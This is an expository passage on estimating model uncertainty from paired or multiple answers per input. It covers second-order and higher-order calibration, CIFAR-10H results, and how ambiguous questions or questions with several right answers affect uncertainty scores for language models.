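### Predicting one answer after seeing the other

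Daniel Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who does not already know the subject. The method has four steps:

1. Collect two independent answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each input $x$.
2. Train a model with the usual cross-entropy loss to predict the pair. A language model can do this by reading the question, predicting the first answer, and then predicting the second with the first in view. A classifier with ten classes can output a ten-by-ten table of probabilities.
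3. For a new input, take a possible answer $y$ and compute its probability as a first answer, $\hat p_1(y \mid x)$.
4. Insert $y$ as the first answer and compute the probability that the second is also $y$, written $\hat p_2(y \mid y, x)$.

The new input needs no human answers, because the model uses its own candidate in step 4. The gain from seeing that candidate gives the estimated model uncertainty:

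$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p_1(y \mid x)\,\big(\hat p_2(y \mid y, x) - \hat p_1(y \mid x)\big).$$

For the fair coin, seeing one head leaves the probability of another at 0.5, so $\hat V = 0$. For the coin with the unknown bias, seeing one head raises that probability to 0.82, so $\hat V = 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$, which is the variance in the table.

Johnson and colleagues prove that calibrated prediction of pairs is equivalent to a property they call second-order calibration. Ordinary calibration requires the predicted probabilities to equal the average true probabilities within each group of inputs that the model treats alike. Second-order calibration also requires the model's reported variances and covariances to match those of the true probabilities within each group. Pair calibration and second-order calibration are equivalent because a table of pair probabilities contains the same information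 as the averages and covariances together. Each covariance is a pair probability minus the product of the two corresponding averages.

For a calibrated pair model, the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probability equals $\hat V$. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often the gap can be large. If $\hat V$ is 0.0005, at least 95 per cent of inputs with that value have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction. If $\hat V$ is 0.16, the same formula gives a distance of 1.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

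Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a correction for two-class problems. On held-out pairs, it computes

$$\frac{(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)}{\hat V},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The numerator is the product from the regression case. They use the average of this ratio to rescale the intervals, which requires no assumption about the true probabilities. The ratio works for any method that reports a probability and a variance, including averaging over an approximate posterior. An average well below 1 would mean that the posterior's variance is too large for its actual errors, and an average above 1 that it is too small. Their own illustration used a million pairs, although its purpose was to guarantee narrow intervals, which takes more data than detecting a large fault.

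### Overstated and understated uncertainty

Many earlier methods misjudge the uncertainty of an underfitted model, some reporting too little and others too much. Johnson and colleagues show this with a two-class task whose true probabilities contain both slow and fast variation. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier missed the fast part and reported almost no uncertainty there, even with a large training set. Evidential deep learning reported high uncertainty in a region it had fitted well. The pair model also underfitted, but its reported uncertainty matched its error.

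The pair model succeeds here because an answer gives information about which input it came from, even when the network cannot tell the inputs apart. In the earlier example, two neighbouring inputs have the answers +1 and −1. A pair model that cannot distinguish them can still learn that a first answer of +1 always comes with a second answer of +1.

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10H, the CIFAR-10 test pictures with about 50 human labels each. Johnson and colleagues pretrained on a related dataset with three labels per picture, trained further on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested on the other half. The competing methods trained on the same two labels as separate examples, so the pair models had no extra data. In a harder version, they added classes with more label noise and scrambled the central pixels to make underfitting more likely. The table compares the reported variance with the squared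 gap between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' label frequencies, summed over classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10H, reported | CIFAR-10H, actual | Harder version, reported | Harder version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Single network, all doubt counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
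| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-preserving network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's reported variance was the same on both tasks, although its actual error almost tripled. The single network overstated its error, as expected of a method that assumes noiseless labels. The better pair model's reported variance was close to its actual error on both tasks, and its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 labels matched the ensemble's 94.9 per cent. This pair model also had the lowest second-order calibration error, at 0.009 against 0.039 for the ensemble. That measure compares variance and error within bins, because the averages could hide errors that cancel. On small datasets, the pair models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty against them.

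For long answers, the ratio $\hat p_1/\hat p_2$ serves as a confidence score. Suppose a model knows a digit of $\pi$ and has ten equally likely ways of stating it. Each statement has a probability of 0.1 whether or not the model is shown that statement first, so its confidence is 1. If the model is instead guessing among ten digits and has only one way to state each, seeing the statement first raises its probability from 0.1 to 1, so the confidence is 0.1. For a calibrated model, one minus the average confidence is an upper limit on the share of statements that the true source would never produce.

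They tested this on a transformer with 19 million weights, trained on pairs of true statements about digits of $\pi$. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave a confidence of 0.09 to a statement that the digit is spelled "seven" and 0.53 to a statement that it is even. Both are about right for a guess, since roughly a tenth of the digits are sevens and half are even. But the confidence for "That's the number six" was 0.29, about three times too high. Across all samples, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. A few malformed answers had confidences of about 10,000, although a calibrated model's confidence can never exceed 1.

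A final experiment shows that how to interpret the result depends on what the two answers share. The model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model's input showed the patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the same unsafe patch, so the first path gave evidence of where it was. When the patch was hidden, a confidence threshold rejected every path across the ice and kept the paths around the lake. If the two demonstrations had come from different episodes, the first would have given no evidence about the ice in the second, and the experts' choice of path would have looked like ordinary noise.

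### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to $k$ answers per input. In its example, a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half a bone that clearly doesn't. Two doctors judging each scan independently would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

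A higher-order predictor, such as a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble, outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues call it higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the distribution of true class probabilities across all inputs that receive the same prediction. The estimated label noise is then correct on average over those inputs. This definition requires no assumptions about the data, so it can also be used to judge a badly fitted posterior.

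Two answers per input determine the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not the whole distribution. Suppose 32 per cent of coins always land heads, 32 per cent always land tails and 36 per cent are fair. Two tosses of the same coin agree 82 per cent of the time. The same is true of a second mixture, in which half the coins have a 0.9 chance of landing heads and half have a 0.1 chance, so pairs of tosses cannot distinguish the two. Four tosses can, because all four match 68.5 per cent of the time in the first mixture and 65.6 per cent in the second. Noise measured as average variance is 0.09 for both mixtures, but measured as average entropy it is 0.36 bits for the first and 0.47 for the second. Two answers per input are therefore enough to measure noise as variance, but measuring it as entropy takes more than two.

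Their simplest method works with a classifier already trained on single labels. It groups inputs with similar predictions, collects $k$ labels for some inputs in each group, and reports the collection of those inputs' label frequencies as the prediction for the whole group. On CIFAR-10H, with 100 groups, the estimates of label noise became more accurate as $k$ increased, including beyond two. Pictures whose uncertainty was mostly model uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or cropped closely, but people still recognised them easily. However, the network may distinguish pictures that share a group, so some of the reported model uncertainty may come from the grouping rather than the network.

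The guarantee can require a lot of data. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 1,000 inputs per group when there are two classes and each input has two labels. With ten classes, it gives about 8,200 inputs per group with two labels each, or almost 13 million with ten labels each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the CIFAR-10H experiment produced useful estimates with far fewer inputs.

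*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed groups by adding a little random noise to the model's reported mean and variance, then fitting smooth functions to the paired labels. The error in its estimate of second-order calibration shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The paper also uses the fitted functions to correct the reported variance. One test used an ensemble of 20 networks, deliberately undertrained on 24 examples. The correction raised the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the true variance of the class probabilities from 0.10 to 0.74. But it used 20,000 pairs of labels, which could also be used to train a much better ensemble. The test therefore shows that the correction works, but not that it is the best use of the data.

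A related definition needs only one label per input. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted distribution over probabilities, the outcome's frequency equals the mean of that distribution. A model fails if its 50 per cent forecasts come true 40 per cent of the time when its reported variance is low and 60 per cent of the time when the variance is high. The definition does not test whether the variance is right. For an equal mix of coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that reports 50 per cent and no variance for every coin would pass.

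### Questions with several right answers

Most uncertainty scores for language models measure how improbable an answer is or how much repeated answers differ. Both can be high even when the model knows the subject well. If $N$ answers are equally correct and the model gives each a probability of $1/N$, the usual score for each is $\log N$, which grows with the number of correct answers.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one was too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models and judged each score by how well it ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

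All the scores did worse on questions with several right answers. Performance fell from 0.644 to 0.392 for semantic density, the best score on single-answer questions, and from 0.611 to 0.262 for the model's stated confidence. Correct answers received higher uncertainty when a question had several right answers than when it had one, so their uncertainty overlapped more with that of wrong answers.

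Vague questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification, and usually picked one reading and answered it consistently. Their uncertainty was lower on these questions than on other questions they had answered wrongly, so the scores were too low to flag a vague question. Goloburda and colleagues describe this as ambiguity deflating the estimates, but because the comparison is between different questions, it doesn't show that making a question vaguer lowers a model's uncertainty.

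### Detecting ambiguity separately

One response is to estimate ambiguity with a separate model and use that estimate to interpret the uncertainty score. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and used an ambiguity detector to weight the two. They used the same ranking measure as Goloburda and colleagues. For the language model Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings, the result improved from 0.421 to 0.513 when the error predictors used only semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ. With all six uncertainty scores, the result improved only from 0.555 to 0.571.

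The detector is weak, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.73, yet it often helped more than the true ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that its graded probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no labels. The detector may also pass on other information about errors, since its inputs include uncertainty scores that a predictor with a single score lacks. On the trivia questions, one score improved from 0.204 to 0.568 with the detector but fell slightly, to 0.196, with the ambiguity labels. Those labels came from a language model and may be unreliable, but the detector's large gain is unlikely to come from ambiguity alone. The small improvement when all six scores are used is better evidence of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

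Another approach is to have a language model list the possible meanings of a question. "When did The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. Earlier methods had the model answer each version and measured how much the answers differed. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. A model that has not learned about the British series may give the American date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent versions differently, which makes an unambiguous question look ambiguous.

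Their method groups the generated clarifications by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, its AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it generated between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens. The two approaches were about equal on AmbigQA, so generating fewer tokens is the clearer advantage. An AUROC of 0.633 is not far above the chance level of 0.5. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that the clarifying model may miss readings or invent them, and their method does not cover clear questions with several right answers.

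Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the uncertainty that a clarification would remove from the noise that would remain. They point out that we cannot tell the two apart using ordinary data, which has one answer to each prompt, because the same spread of answers can come from a complete question with a random answer or from an incomplete question whose answer is fixed once the intended meaning is clear.

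They use generated clarifications to split a model's uncertainty into the part that clarification would remove and the noise that would remain. For a small Gemma language model, the removable part detected passages with missing information with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.54 for the remaining noise. The remaining noise was better at predicting wrong answers to complete questions, at 0.73 against 0.56, but total uncertainty, computed without clarifications, reached 0.77. The clarifications therefore helped to decide when to ask the user a question but did not improve error detection.

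A second human answer could help check such estimates if we know whether both people had the same meaning in mind. Suppose "Who won the championship in 2024?" is equally likely to refer to either of two sports, each with a different winner. Two people who interpret the question independently agree half the time, while two people who know which sport the user meant always agree. Using the first kind of pair treats the ambiguity as noise, and using the second treats it as missing information that the user could supply.

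### The cost of a second answer

Most datasets have only one label per input, and sometimes a second is impossible to get. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, which happens only once. Second answers are easiest to get from crowdsourced annotators, or from a large model used to train a smaller one, since it can answer the same question repeatedly. Labelling every input twice halves the number of inputs that a fixed budget can cover, so it costs less to collect pairs only for a held-out set. With 1,000 held-out pairs for inputs with a 50 per cent forecast, the estimated average squared gap between forecast and true probability has a standard error of about 0.008 or less. That is precise enough to detect the second coin's gap of 0.16 easily, but not small differences or faults confined to a few inputs.

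The two answers must also be independent. Suppose annotators are evenly split between "shirt" and "coat" for a set of ambiguous pictures, but the second annotator can see the first one's answer and copies it 64 per cent of the time. Their labels then agree with probability $0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. This is the same probability as for the coin with the unknown bias, so a pair test would wrongly attribute to the model uncertainty that comes from the pictures. The lack-of-fit test has the same weakness if someone reads one faulty measurement twice instead of repeating the experiment.

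Annotators can also make the same mistake independently. If a boot looks like a sandal in a photograph, two people may both write "sandal". A model that predicts "sandal" with near certainty will gain nothing from seeing the first label, and the test will report no uncertainty. Showing the same photograph to more people would not reveal the error. Someone would have to look at the boot itself or at a photograph from another angle.
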